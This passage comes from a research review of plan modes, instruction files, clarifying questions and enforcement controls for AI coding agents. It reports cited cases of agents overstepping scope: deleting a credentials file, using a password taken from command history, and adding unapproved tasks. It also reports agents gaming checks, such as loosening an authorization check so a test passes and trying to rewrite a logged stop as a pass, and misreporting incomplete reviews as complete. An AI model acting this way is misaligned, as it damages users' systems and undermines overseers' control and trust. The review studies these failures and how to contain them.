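| Token lifetime | One hour, or 24 hours | A longer lifetime gives someone who gets into the mailbox more time to use the link |
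| Single use | The link stops working after a reset, or works until it expires | Someone could reuse an old link to change the password again |
| Storage | Hashes, or readable tokens | A stolen database exposes readable tokens |
| Rate limits | A few requests an hour, or no limit | Without a limit, anyone can flood a user's inbox |
| Reply to an unknown address | The same message for every address, or "no such account" | The second reply reveals who has an account |
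| Logging | Record that a request occurred, or record the whole link | Anyone who can read the logs could use a recorded link |
| New dependencies | Use what the project has, or install a package | Someone has to keep the package up to date |

Seven choices with two options each allow $2^7 = 128$ combinations. The tests in step 5 probably won't reveal a poor choice, because the agent writes them for whichever program it built.

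Much smaller requests leave choices open too. Wu found between two and five implicit assumptions in the generated code for each of 180 short programming tasks, averaging 3.8. Security choices came up in only 3% of the tasks, but one of them can matter more than all the others. In Wu's login example, the code hashes passwords with MD5, which is weak but would pass any test of whether users can log in.

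### How small risks add up

Suppose the finished feature contains twelve open decisions, and the agent's choice on each has a 95% chance of suiting the developer. If the choices are independent, the chance that all of them suit is

$0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$

An agent that guesses right 19 times out of 20 would still make at least one unwelcome choice in nearly half of such features.

Real choices aren't independent. An agent that mistakes a clinic's application for a hobby project may get the logging, the rate limits and the reply to unknown addresses all wrong, while one that realizes it serves a clinic may get all three right. If each of the twelve choices has a 95% chance of suiting the developer, the chance that they all do could be anywhere from 40%, if no two mistakes occur together ($1 - 12 \times 0.05$), to 95%, if mistakes always occur together.

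The calculation also counts every mistake equally, so an oddly worded log message is as bad as a readable token. If $p_i$ is the chance that choice $i$ suits the developer and $c_i$ is the cost of getting it wrong, and the costs simply add up, the expected cost is

$\sum_i (1-p_i)\,c_i$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan leaves twelve choices to the agent and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. Eleven of the mistakes would each take ten minutes to fix, and the twelfth would take 20 hours. The expected repair time is about 66 minutes, whether or not the choices are independent, and 60 of those minutes come from the twelfth choice. A developer with time to check only one choice should check that one, even though the agent is no more likely to get it wrong than the others.

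### What fills the gaps

The agent makes most of the detailed choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to identify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. The model worked from transcripts, so it may have missed choices that nobody mentioned, and the agent probably made most of those.

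Some of the agent's choices come from habits it learned in training. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements and found that models often satisfied ones the prompt left out, but not consistently. Performance on these unstated requirements was also more likely to get worse when the model was updated. A developer whose agent has always chosen one-hour links can't be sure that the next version will. The harness also adds its own instructions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) compared 1,886 releases of five coding agents and found that updates occasionally changed the instructions on coding style.

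The existing code also settles some choices, if the agent notices the relevant part. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moving an old system to new code kept the rules written as explicit checks but missed others that depended on optional parameters or settings. One missed rule prevented users from deleting protected codes, and the program loaded part of the list of these codes from a database at startup. Similarly, an agent might not notice that the mail function skips unconfirmed addresses if this depends on a stored setting.

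### When the instruction file is out of date

Many projects have an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the agent reads at the start of every session. This file can fill many gaps in a plan, but it may be out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might tell the agent to report messages with `print` when every module used `logging`. Each kind of conflict appeared in both directions across the projects, so a model's general preference for one convention couldn't explain the results.

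Claude Code and Codex CLI then added a feature to each project. The request described the feature but, as a plan might, left out conventions. The agents followed the stale file in 90.1% of their choices (649 of 720) and the existing code in 4.2%.

Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex changed working code so that it obeyed the file, which broke the project's original tests in 17 cases. Xu and Wu think the agents follow the file because the harness presents it as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that malicious text in a web page or file can't take control of an agent.

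Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the code when it conflicts with the documentation, raised the share of choices that matched the code to 91.4%. This supports the explanation and is an easy fix when the file is stale. But a conflict can also mean that a team has just adopted a new convention and hasn't updated the old code yet. The agent would then follow the old convention, and the study didn't include such cases. A plan that listed the conflict would let the developer decide.

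### Guessing which object the user meant

When neither the code nor a file settles a choice, the agent can ask or guess. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 69 kinds of operations work, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. The researchers wrote 32 versions of each instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts, varying how clearly it stated the action, how exactly it identified the target and how far any damage could spread. The correct action and the environment stayed the same for every version of a task, so differences in behavior came from the wording.

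When agents acted, they affected the wrong object, went further than necessary, or both in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Of all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe, compared with 8.6% when the description of the target was vaguest. Agents acted about as often when the possible damage was greater, in 64.0% of runs on shared or production systems and 65.5% on contained systems.

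The agents worked without approval prompts, and some of the models were small, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so these rates don't predict how often a leading agent makes such mistakes in ordinary use. The effect of a vague target is more likely to carry over to plans. If a project has two kinds of token and the developer approves the step "remove the old token code", the agent may delete the code for the kind the developer meant to keep.

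### The cost of a more detailed plan

A more detailed plan would expose more of these choices, but each extra line makes the plan harder to read. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks for access control in a system for reviewing conference papers. The agent's plan hides the reviewers' names from authors but not the authors' names from reviewers. This is one point in a long plan, and a developer who finds it easiest to accept the whole plan may not realize it was a choice.

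Detail written too early is also more likely to be wrong. Liu and colleagues' agents followed plans that gave incorrect line numbers and named a file that didn't exist. A vaguer plan would have left them free to look for the right code. Details of the code also go out of date sooner. This may be a common problem, since over three-quarters of the specifications in Agarwal and colleagues' sample include such details.

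Agents can have trouble with long lists of requirements too. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that putting every requirement into one prompt made performance worse. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding structural constraints, such as required layers in the code, lowered agents' test pass rate by an average of 27 percentage points.

These drawbacks are a reason to specify some choices in detail and leave others open. "Links expire after one hour" is short, records something the agent can't learn from the code, and stays correct if someone renames a function. The agent can usually choose a name for the column that stores the expiry time when it writes the code.

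### Asking questions before the work

An agent can settle an open decision by asking about it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance site Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent could question a simulated client, but then had to build the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without asking questions, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% after asking questions.

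Part of Luna's gain came from learning details the tests required, such as how to start the program, so asking questions may help less in an existing project. Asking also doesn't guarantee that a model understands the answers. After the client had fully explained requirements that were initially hidden, the nine models tested still gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of them.

Agents also need to choose their questions well. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on programming problems with known gaps. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself whether to ask, 59% of its questions were useful, but they covered only 15% of the gaps. The paper's method takes a possible question, generates two possible answers, writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups of programs consistently produce different results. This raised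 GPT-5.5's coverage to 37%, with half its questions useful.

Better questions barely improved the code, however, perhaps because the model could already guess many of the answers. The share of programs that passed the tests rose from 62.5% to 64.6%. The method could also discard an important question, such as whether to store tokens in readable form or as hashes, because both kinds of program may give the same results on every input tested.

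Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found in *Asking What Matters* that results often leveled off or fell as agents asked more questions, because irrelevant answers cluttered the context. They trained a small model to ask about information that affects success and that users can supply. The model matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Questions about visible behavior were easier to answer than questions about a program's internal state. But the study's simulated user could look up each answer in the complete issue, while a real developer may not have thought about rate limits until the agent asks.

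### When to ask

The best time for an agent to ask a question depends on what information is missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents the missing information at different points in a task. On a benchmark of tool use, agents missing part of the goal succeeded 40% of the time if they never received it, 78% if they received it 10% of the way through, and 50% if they received it 30% of the way through. (Success means that at least one of three attempts succeeded.) Supplying missing inputs, such as which data source to use, still helped somewhat halfway through. On coding tasks, supplying a missing constraint helped even near the end, raising success from 56% to 68%.

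In a separate test, three models that could choose when to ask questions asked them too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked any. These models are now old, but the results support asking about goals before an agent starts building.

An agent that asks too early may not yet know what is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Plan mode is a good time to ask about such gaps, because the agent explores the project first and the user can still change the goal before any edits.

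### Stating assumptions and ranking decisions

An agent can also state an assumption in the plan and let the user correct it. If the plan says "I will make links last 24 hours unless you prefer otherwise", a developer who agrees doesn't need to reply. But the agent has to notice that it is making an assumption, and models are unreliable at this. Even with finished code to examine, the best open model setup in Wu's study scored only 0.66 out of 1 at matching the reference list of decisions.

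Fang and colleagues found similar gaps in Claude Code's descriptions of what it had done. They built a plugin that combines the agent's own account with an independent review of the request and the code changes. In their test, the same model did the work and the review, but it didn't see the agent's account when reviewing. Of the 262 decisions the plugin listed across 40 small tasks, 116 came only from the review and 89 came only from the agent's account. A separate review is therefore worth having, but even the combined list may be incomplete.

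A long list of assumptions can be as hard to read as a long plan, so the order matters. The plugin orders decisions by how much they affect, when they take effect and how hard they are to reverse. For the password-reset plan, sorting by $(1-p_i)c_i$ would probably put token storage and the reply to unknown addresses near the top, and the wording of log messages at the bottom. The agent would have to estimate both $p_i$ and $c_i$, and it could get $c_i$ wrong if it doesn't know whose application it is.

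Kasibatla and colleagues tested a tool called Aporia with 14 programmers. Aporia asks yes-or-no questions, keeps the answers as a list of decisions that the programmer can edit, and writes tests for each one. It doesn't rank the decisions by consequence. The programmers made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, which ran the same model, and didn't report significantly more effort. They also understood the result better. When they later described the rules their program enforced, 4.7% of their statements were wrong with Aporia and 12.1% with Claude Code. The study was small, the tasks lasted 25 minutes, and the tests may have contributed to the difference.

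### Pausing for a new choice

Some decisions come up only after approval, such as what to do when a mail function skips unconfirmed addresses. If the agent didn't notice this while exploring, a list written beforehand would leave it out, so the agent has to pause when it finds out. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code already stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it.

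Agents may not stop to ask questions at the right moments. On Trinh and colleagues' software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 69.1% of the time with complete information and 9.4% when it had to decide when to ask for missing details. The benchmark exaggerates the effect of a missed question, because an agent can't pass a task unless it resolves every gap. Still, the model asked about only 35% of the gaps in these tasks. Training a smaller model to ask useful questions improved both its questions and its success rate, so agents can get better at this.

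The harness also affects how often an agent asks questions. Ji and colleagues found that the same OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, another coding agent. They suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it. Agents in their study asked more often when the target was unclear, but not when a mistake could do more damage, so a user may need to tell the agent to pause before doing anything it can't undo.

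Pausing for every new choice would bring back the constant interruptions that plan modes let users avoid. One way to limit the pauses is a test from a prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which has the agent consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or probably has an unstated preference. By that test, the agent can name a new function without asking, but it should pause before changing the shared mail function, because the developer probably cares who receives the newsletters.

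## What holds the agent to the plan after approval

Most plan modes that block edits stop doing so once the user approves the plan. After that, an instruction to pause before changing a shared mail function, for example, works only if the agent remembers and follows it. Developers can instead use software that blocks the change or detects it afterward.

### Three kinds of enforcement

Hartman (2026), in *Introducing Consort*, sorts spec-driven tools by what the agent is able to ignore:

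- Enforcement by persuasion relies on instructions. Hartman's example is superpowers, a set of instruction files that tells the agent to write a failing test before any code. The agent can skip the test or edit it later.
- Enforcement by front-loaded structure puts the effort into a good specification and plan, then trusts the agent to build from them. Hartman's example is Spec Kit, where tests are optional and the constitution is text for the agent to read.
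- Controls the agent cannot edit are programs that run around the agent, such as one that decides whether the work has passed its tests.

In most plan modes, as in the Spec Kit example, the user reviews the plan carefully, but the harness then applies permissions unrelated to it. *From Prompt to Process* (2026), a comparison of such frameworks, similarly identifies Spec Kit's biggest weakness as its dependence on the agent interpreting the documents well.

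Consort, which Hartman built at the data company Databricks, uses controls of the last kind. The user approves a specification and a list of tests, and Consort stores a hash of both, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. An ordinary program then determines which step comes next, much like the executors that impose a plan's order. One agent handles the tests and another writes the code. If an agent tries to delete or weaken a test, Consort flags it. The tests run on a disposable copy of the real database, and Consort records a success only when they pass, whatever the agent reports. A later feature can make an old test wrong, so Consort has a fixed rule for replacing such tests.

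Hartman compares Consort with four other tools by their features, not by the code they produce. Hartman has not yet tested whether Consort leads to better code, but has registered that hypothesis for a future experiment. The third category is becoming less unusual. While Hartman was revising the paper, one of the four tools, BMAD, added a program that runs BMAD's steps and blocks work that fails quality checks unless a person waives them.

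### Turning lines of a plan into checks

Software can enforce a line of a plan only after someone turns it into a condition a program can test. The harness can't use a line such as "change the login code" to determine which files the agent may edit.

A list of permitted files holds the agent to the plan, because the harness can compare each edit with the list and refuse any that fall outside it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* mentions a similar system called Claim Plane, in which agents declare what they intend to change and software refuses undeclared changes that pass through it. Few projects seem to set such limits. The same paper cites a search of 10,008 repositories in which fewer than 1% of agents' configuration files declared permission boundaries.

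A comparison of files before and after the work can find changes made with any tool, including the shell. If $C$ is the set of files that changed and $D$ is the set that the plan declares, the undeclared changes are $C \setminus D$, the files in $C$ but not in $D$. Suppose the password-reset plan declares the login pages, the token table and their tests, and the agent also changes the mail function. The comparison returns the mail function, and the developer can ask why it changed. The comparison doesn't assess the agent's choices inside the declared files, and it can't show what the agent read or sent over a network, because neither changes a file.

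Tests derived from acceptance criteria, such as the 61-minute test of a reset link, cover some of what happens inside those files. But an agent can pass a test without doing what the developer wanted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a run in which the user asked Claude Code to get a failing test of an administrator's page to pass, and the agent rewrote the authorization check so that it let everyone in.

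| Line in the plan | Possible check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the login pages, the token table and their tests | Compare the changed files with the list | What the agent wrote in those files |
| Reset links expire after one hour | Try a link after 61 minutes | Cases that no test tries |
| Add no new packages | Compare the project's list of packages before and after | Very little |
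| Write a failing test before the feature | Look up the order of events in the log | Whether the test is any good |
| Report which tests you ran | Compare the report with the log | Whether those tests were enough |
| Keep the design simple | Ask a person or a model to read the code | Readers may disagree |

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) automated many such checks with eight kinds of rule, including ones for file paths, the number of changed lines, and which commands the agent ran. It sorted developers' constraints into ten categories, and some constraints in every category needed a model's judgment.

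### Telling the agent what is out of scope

The easiest control to add is a sentence in the plan about what the agent must leave alone. Qu and colleagues tested how much this helps. Their scenarios are harmless requests that an agent can complete without overstepping, but that give it a chance to do more than it was asked. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files, one of which is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four products they ran deleted the credentials file.

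A pilot tested Claude Code on 76 scenarios. Each request had two versions, identical except that one stated what was authorized and what was out of scope. The table shows how often the agent did something out of scope.

| Model | With the scope statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Qu and colleagues treat this as a warning to benchmark builders. If the prompt spells out the boundary, the agent only has to match its actions to the text, and the benchmark no longer measures whether it can work out the boundary itself. But a developer with an approved plan wants the agent to match the text, so for that use the pilot looks encouraging.

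The full study found a much weaker effect. It had 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, and varied the scope statement along with four other features, such as the style of the prompt. With GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, the out-of-scope rate was 14.4% without an explicit boundary in the prompt and 11.8% with one. With MiniMax-M2.7, the rates were 13.2% and 10.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The pilot used hand-picked scenarios and ran each one with and without the statement, which makes an effect easier to detect, and Qu and colleagues regard its result as an upper bound. The pilot's results were also less stable. When it was repeated with MiniMax-M2.7, the rate without the statement was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. A scope statement is still worth writing because it takes little effort, but developers can't rely on it to keep the agent in bounds.

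The choice of product made a bigger difference in the full study:

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Qu and colleagues say OpenHands' rates are low because it asks before continuing. But the cause isn't certain, because they had switched off the products' confirmation prompts and the products also differ in their instructions and tools. With the prompts on, users might have stopped some of these actions.

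The researchers found out-of-scope actions by comparing file hashes before and after each run and by logging the agent's commands. The log was necessary because some actions only involved reading. In one run, an agent that was asked to deploy a service searched the user's command history for a database password and used it. The method can only detect violations of boundaries that someone listed in advance. When two people rechecked 50 runs, they found no out-of-scope actions that the rules had missed, but they judged 6 of the 25 flagged runs to be false alarms.

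### How many constraints agents keep

Zhu and colleagues tested constraints of the kind a careful developer might put in a plan. An agent fixing a bug might have to edit only one folder, reproduce the bug before fixing it, and add a test before reporting that it has finished. The benchmark has 358 tasks with 2,836 single constraints. Another 600 items check whether the agent handled related constraints correctly, such as by doing two things in the required order.

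The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness, satisfied 70.1% of the single constraints and 63.7% of the relations. It passed every item on only 19.0% of tasks. It fixed the underlying problem on 43.6% of tasks, so on at least 24.6% it produced a working fix but broke at least one constraint.

The 19.0% figure is harsh, because forgetting to list a command counts as much as breaking a public interface. An agent also fails if it gives up a low-priority constraint to protect a more important one, even when its instructions say to do that. Tasks average 9.6 items each, and this system passed 69.0% of items overall. If every item had the same independent chance of passing, the system would pass a checklist of average length only about 3% of the time ($0.69^{9.6}$). The actual rate is much higher, probably because failures cluster in certain tasks and some checklists are short.

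Agents were better at keeping changes within scope than at reporting on their work. Seven models, each in two harnesses, satisfied an average of 66.6% of constraints on the scope of changes, 56.6% of those on testing and 41.0% of those on reporting. They also had trouble with order, satisfying 46.7% of the requirements that one thing come before another. Order is also harder to judge, and the judge model agreed with people less often on these items.

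These figures probably overstate how much the constraints influenced the agents, because some of the 70.1% must be things the agents would have done anyway. Zhu and colleagues also ran the tasks without constraints, but for those runs they reported only whether the agent fixed the problem. The test included none of the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

### What the agent's own report is worth

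A developer who doesn't read the log may rely on the agent's final message to learn whether it followed the plan. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested how far such messages can be trusted. The researchers gave 12 models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them what their review had covered. All the files fit in the models' context windows. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the model.

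By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete reviews, 52.8% claimed to be complete and another 27.5% didn't mention the gap, so about four in five were misleading. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

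Requiring agents to use subagents led them to read more files but didn't make their reports more honest. Of the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100% were misleading, depending on the model.

The jobs involved reviewing files, not writing code, and the researchers deliberately made them demanding, so the rates may not apply to an ordinary feature. But plans often contain similar steps. If the password-reset plan includes a step to check every place that uses the mail function, the agent's report that it has done so is weak evidence, and the log of tool calls is much better.

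Studies of programming have found the same tendency. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated success. One agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests, but had pushed its work to a different branch from the one the user was waiting for. *AgentSWE* (2026) found nine final reports that the record contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure was contradicted. A developer can therefore trust a report that admits skipping part of the plan more than one that claims completion.

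### Approval at every stage, by instruction

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, by Abdo and Brom, describes a Claude Code workflow in which the agent has to run such checks on itself. Work passes through a decision record, a specification, a plan, a task list, execution and archiving. A reviewer subagent checks each document against a fixed list of defects for that stage, and the user then approves the document before the next stage begins.

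During execution, a coordinating agent gives each task to a new executor subagent, along with a list of the files it may change. Before each round, the coordinating agent records the path, size and modification time of every file in the project's main folder. After each block of tasks, it makes a new list and compares the two. If a file that no completed task declared has changed, it should stop the round. The only restriction Claude Code enforced was limiting the reviewer to read-only tools. Almost everything else relied on what Hartman calls persuasion, since the same model was responsible for following the rules and checking that it had followed them.

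Abdo and Brom used the workflow for nine features in seven projects in September and October 2026. The work included a numerical solver, Python programs, books and the paper itself. Agents finished 288 of 581 planned tasks, and five features reached the end of their task lists. The logs contain 247 checks, and the coordinating agent flagged 11 of them.

| Source of the undeclared change | Flagged checks | What happened |
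|---|---|---|
| Cloud-sync program | 6 | The check stopped the round three times. Two rounds stopped because a task had failed. Once, the coordinating agent deleted the files without asking, and the round then paused |
| Coordinating agent, mostly at the authors' request | 3 | Work continued |
| A task's verification command | 1 | Work continued |
| Executor | 1 | The check stopped the round |

The executor mostly kept to its declared files. Its only undeclared change in the folder was cache files left by a syntax check. However, it broke other rules, for example by refactoring code that nobody had asked it to change.

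The coordinating agent was less reliable and, when deciding whether a rule applied, tended to favor continuing. In one round it logged a stop, then seconds later ran a script meant to change that entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but four minutes later the agent checked the next block without having heard from the authors. Some checks it recorded as clean also contained undeclared changes. At least three times, it made a new starting list that already included changes from outside the tasks. The 11 flagged checks are therefore an undercount, and nobody can work out the full number because the agent saved lists only for whole rounds.

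The most serious case began with an ambiguous message. The coordinating agent was revising a book and asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The authors asked it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The agent took this as consent to replace the figures and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved them, but the agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes. When the authors noticed, they had the replacement undone.

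The file check flagged the undoing but apparently not the replacement, presumably because the added tasks had declared their files. Catching the replacement requires comparing the work with the version the user approved, which Consort keeps frozen.

The reviewer reported a blocking problem in its first review of 15 of the 20 documents for which reports survive. It often objected to technical claims without proof, subjective acceptance criteria, and verification steps that couldn't run as written. Nobody confirmed how many of these problems were real defects. The reviewer also wasn't always independent, because in 39 of 81 recorded requests the coordinating agent added text of its own, such as claims that it had already fixed earlier problems.

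The study had no control group, so it can't show that the file lists or the checks kept the executor within bounds. Abdo and Brom also designed the workflow they studied and were its only users. Under their direction, Claude Code analyzed logs that it had written itself, and no second person checked how it classified the cases. The incidents show some ways such controls can fail, but not how often they would fail for other users.

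### Putting the limits in software

Abdo and Brom suggest moving the file check and the power to stop work outside the model. They also want a formal way for users to request changes during a round, since several undeclared changes came from their own requests. They haven't tested either idea.

In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) compared software-enforced and prompt-only limits on one job, translating a large particle-physics program from Fortran to C++. In one setup, an agent wrote code and another reviewed it, while software capped the number of steps and tool calls. They built the same loop in Claude Code but stated the limits only in the prompt. Abdo and Brom report that, in that study, loops with prompt-only limits exceeded them, and one reached 67 iterations against a limit of 30.

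The loop with enforced limits translated about as many files as a workflow with many agents, at about a third of the cost per file. The two also differed in how many agents they used, so we can't credit the saving to enforcement alone. Step limits are unusually easy to enforce, because a program only has to count. To judge the translation, the team compared the translated program's numerical results with the original's, and a person had to approve each stage. That comparison isn't possible for a new feature such as password reset, which has no earlier version.

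*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) adds automatic checks to Spec Kit. Before each stage, a read-only step searches the repository for relevant code and conventions. After each stage, another step checks the result, for example by confirming that the files named in the plan exist. After implementation, this second step runs the project's tests. The researchers tested four workflows on 32 features in five projects, 128 runs in all, and a model scored the code from 1 to 5. The times are averages for completed runs.

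| Way of working | Quality score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to code | 3.46 | 14.4 |
| Straight to code, with checks | 3.50 | 15.5 |
| Spec Kit | 3.51 | 24.0 |
| Spec Kit, with checks | 3.66 | 37.2 |

The checks raised Spec Kit's score by 0.15, a statistically significant but small gain, and added 13 minutes. When people compared the code from six tasks without knowing which version was which, 19 of 60 votes favored Spec Kit without the checks, 8 favored it with them and 33 were ties. The software approved every plan automatically, so the study measures the effect of the documents and the checks, not of a user's review.

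In every setup, the finished code passed at least 99.7% of the projects' tests, but average quality scores were only around 3.5. Passing the tests could show that the agent hadn't broken existing behavior, but it was little evidence that the agent had built the new feature well. On a separate set of bug fixes, the checks raised the success rate from 56.5% to 58.2%. They helped most where a test directly exercised the fault, and less where the fix depended on database state or on how parts of the program worked together. For password reset, the existing tests wouldn't reveal that unconfirmed users never receive their links unless one of the tests covered those users.

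## What people notice and change when they review a plan

In the test of Spec Kit's added checks, software approved every plan. A person who approves a plan is supposed to use judgment, but clicking "Yes" doesn't show that they did. For an approval to be informed, the reviewer must read the plan, understand it, and be able to spot a bad step and change it.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. Suppose a password-reset plan includes the step "send the link with the existing mail function", and that function skips unconfirmed addresses. One developer skims the plan and misses the step. A second reads it but doesn't know how the function works. A third knows how it works but doesn't realize that unconfirmed users will never get their links. A fourth sees the problem and has the agent change the function, which also sends newsletters, so people who never confirmed their addresses start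 getting them. A log of approvals would look the same for all four. Even a reviewer who meets every condition can't judge choices the plan leaves out.

### Reading and understanding

There is little direct evidence of how closely developers read plans, though few of the specification users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read their specifications in full. The Aporia study by Kasibatla and colleagues gives better evidence of how well people understand what they approved. When the study's 14 programmers described their program's rules from memory, seven voiced doubts about the design they had made with Claude Code. One realized that the plan had not properly handled all the roles and paper statuses, and said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

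The programmers also rated their confidence before and after describing the rules. With Aporia, which had asked them about design decisions during the task, the two ratings correlated strongly (0.70). With Claude Code, the correlation was 0.26, which could be chance in such a small group. So for Claude Code, how confident programmers felt at the end of a task was a poor guide to how confident they would be after going through the details.

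Programmers didn't always pay attention when they were asked questions, either. One admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" to some of Aporia's questions. Improving a plan also requires some knowledge of the code. The same programmer added a rule to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors, although the application didn't store that information.

### A plan mode for spreadsheets

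In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with a plan mode in Microsoft Excel. The agent first asked clarifying questions, which users could skip. It then wrote a plan of at most seven steps, one sentence each, without low-level detail. Users could edit, reorder or delete steps, and could run the plan up to a chosen step to see the workbook at that point.

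In early experiments, a single agent had instructions for both planning and acting. It sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet during planning, or the plan during execution. The researchers split it into two agents that shared a conversation, and gave the planning agent no tools for editing the spreadsheet.

Each of the 24 participants did one task with the plan mode and a similar one with an agent that started work immediately. Half the participants created a budget and a schedule, and the others used data to choose a vacation and a movie. The table gives averages, except in the last row.

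| Measure | With plan mode | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements stated in reply to the agent's questions | 44% | About 3% |
| Requirements stated after seeing the plan | About 8% | None |
| Requirements stated after seeing edits to the workbook | 14% | 41% |
| Turns spent refining the workbook | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| All turns | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Minutes | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Tokens the model generated | 11,000 | 17,000 |
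| Participants very satisfied with the workbook | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

Participants told the agent more before it started and corrected less afterward. Most of this change came from the questions, and participants answered 88 of the 99. The plan itself prompted few new requirements. Only 10 participants changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly instead of through the chat. Six used the option to run part of it.

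Participants still preferred the plan mode on nearly every measure of creative support and collaboration, and 14 of them praised being able to edit or rearrange the steps. Kumar and colleagues call this "control without action" and consider it valuable in itself. It may make a tool more pleasant to use, but high ratings therefore aren't evidence of careful review.

The finished workbooks didn't differ much. Budgets made without the plan mode had more tables (a median of 10.5, compared with 4.5) but contained similar information. Perhaps the questions drew out only what participants would have said later anyway. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that participants may have deferred to the agent's idea of what mattered, since they answered its questions and mostly left its plan unchanged.

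The shift toward stating requirements earlier will probably carry over to professional programmers. Kasibatla and colleagues saw something similar when programmers made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to Aporia's questions as to Claude Code's. The lack of difference in the results may not carry over, because someone making a budget can see a missing category and ask for it, while a developer can't tell from a working reset page that the application stores its tokens in readable form. Catching such problems in the plan could matter more for programmers. Running part of a plan is also less useful for programs, which may not work until every part is done.

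Programmers who already know what they want may gain less. The nine participants who gave the most requirements at the start enjoyed working without the plan mode more. The ratings are also uncertain because the researchers work for Microsoft, which has since released the feature, and because their tutorial demonstrated the plan mode's interface, which may have influenced participants' opinions.

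### Trust in plausible plans that are wrong

Kumar and colleagues couldn't test whether people spot a bad step, because budgets and vacations have no correct answer. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used tasks that have a correct answer. Its 248 participants, recruited online, used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo that wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The study divided them into four groups by whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the assistant at each step.

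All participants did the same six tasks. The researchers rated the assistant's original plans from 1 to 5, and three of the six scored below 5. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The table covers the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the execution.

| Task | Plan's rating | Trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
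| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

A useful reviewer trusts sound plans more often than flawed ones. One can measure this as

$D = P(\text{trust} \mid \text{sound plan}) - P(\text{trust} \mid \text{flawed plan})$

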